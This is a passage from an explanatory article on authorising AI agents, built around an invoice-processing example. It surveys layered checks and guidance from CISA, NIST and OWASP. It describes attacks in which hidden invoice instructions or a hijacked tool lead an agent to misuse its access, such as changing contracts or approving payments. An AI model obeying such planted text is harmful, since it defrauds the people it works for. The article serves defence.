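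Even a complete log can be misleading. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

Capabilities are easier to administer for this task than for most. Invoices arrive every week and need the same handling, so the company can define the permissions once. For an assistant that accepts any request, the company would have to define permissions for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

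Speed is a weak reason to choose between location, identity and capabilities. In Tallam's tests, the core of a policy engine made each decision in a few microseconds. The authorization server adds a network round trip, and the clerk's review takes far longer than either.

### In what order should the checks run?

Companies have good reason to combine the three because each covers something the others miss. The network limits which machines can connect, identity establishes whose permissions count, and capabilities limit those permissions to the task. If N, I and C are the sets of requests that each would allow, a system that requires all three allows only

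N ∩ I ∩ C.

The order of the checks doesn't change this result as long as nobody changes the permissions between them. It does affect how much work a bad request causes and how much of the system an attacker can contact.

Before the agent does anything, the company's software should authenticate the clerk and the agent, work out what both may do, and issue capabilities no broader than that. Each call to the payment system would then go through these checks:

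1. **Network.** The firewall drops connections from machines that have no reason to use the payment system.
2. **Authentication.** The payment system verifies the token and confirms that the sender holds the matching key.
3. **Current permissions.** It confirms that the clerk and the agent still have permission, in case someone removed it that morning.
4. **Capability.** It confirms that the running task covers this operation.
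5. **Values.** Ordinary code compares the amount with a limit and the account number with the supplier's record.
6. **Approval.** The clerk reviews the exact payment before sending it.

The fifth check is the first that can catch the false account number. Approval comes last so the clerk doesn't review requests the software would refuse. If anyone changes the payment after the clerk approves it, the checks have to start again.

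Running the third check only at startup would be risky. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a customer support agent that keeps relying on permission decisions made at startup. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check.

Tallam sees a weakness in letting each layer decide separately, because each has only part of the information. In the proposed design, the system makes one decision using the full chain of delegation and the agent's earlier actions. Network, identity, device and data controls then enforce it, and the action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms. The decision doesn't have to be yes or no. If the invoice agent tried to send a payment, the system could narrow the request to a draft or hold it until the clerk responded.

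This would help with sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination. But with a single decision point, one bad policy can affect every layer. Keeping an independent firewall rule would limit the damage. Tallam tested only the core of the policy engine and has not yet tried the full design with working agents.

### What official guidance recommends

The main guidance on agents from 2025 and 2026 comes from government agencies and a professional community, and none of it is binding.

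The most detailed government advice is the joint guidance with the procurement and support scenarios, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A disclaimer describes the material as general.

The agencies' advice, applied to the invoice agent, would produce a design much like the combined one. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, checking permission for every request, issuing credentials for privileged actions only when needed, and isolating high-risk agents. They also want people to approve actions with serious consequences, and say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

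However, they also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent that reads financial correspondence might not qualify, even if it can't send money. Following this advice strictly would rule out many agents that companies already use.

NIST has been more encouraging, but its advice is less firm. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft consists largely of questions, including how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Its possible uses include agents that analyse sensitive security data, which would be hard to reconcile with the joint guidance. The proposal covers agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted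 outside sources.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" ("Super Intelligence") where the paper used "AI". NIST has published a summary of the responses, is still accepting comments, and plans to produce a practice guide with a working example.

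NIST's post advises against sharing a user's login with an agent and recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It also suggests running agents on employees' own computers inside a sandbox, which limits what the agents can reach.

The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security advice, worked with more than 100 industry experts to list the ten most critical risks for agents (OWASP, 2025). The hidden invoice instruction fits the first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack". The third, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", includes confused deputies. The ninth covers people who trust an agent too much, like the finance employee who approved the fraudulent payment.

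The categories in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) overlap, so the list is better for finding risks than for deciding which check to add. It puts EchoLeak under goal hijacking but the GitHub MCP demonstration under supply chain vulnerabilities, though in both cases a stranger's text led an agent to misuse its user's access.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) also announced the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which defines points in agent software where a company can enforce its own policies while the agent runs. ACS could supply the per-call authorization that Mellafe Zuvic found missing by default in popular frameworks, if their developers adopt it.

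The sources differ most on human approval. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, lists approval for each action among the main protections. NIST warns that relying on it too heavily leads to approval fatigue. The joint guidance takes a middle position, reserving approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm. That seems right for the invoice agent, since the clerk has to review each payment but not each email the agent reads.

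The agencies also recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves unusually, but they don't discuss the risk that one honest mistake could keep an agent from doing its job, as it could with AgentCap.

Capability security gets little explicit attention, though some of its ideas appear under other names. Booth and colleagues don't mention it, but they ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. NIST's post describes Transaction Tokens, a proposed standard intended to help narrow authority as one agent passes work to another. The joint guidance calls for expiry times and a record of each grant when agents delegate.

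The government guidance is weakest on the false account number. The agencies say that agents should consider how far to trust each source of data, but this leaves the judgement to the model that the invoice is meant to mislead. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where data came from and using its origin when deciding on an agent's actions, but they don't yet say which values an invoice should be allowed to supply.
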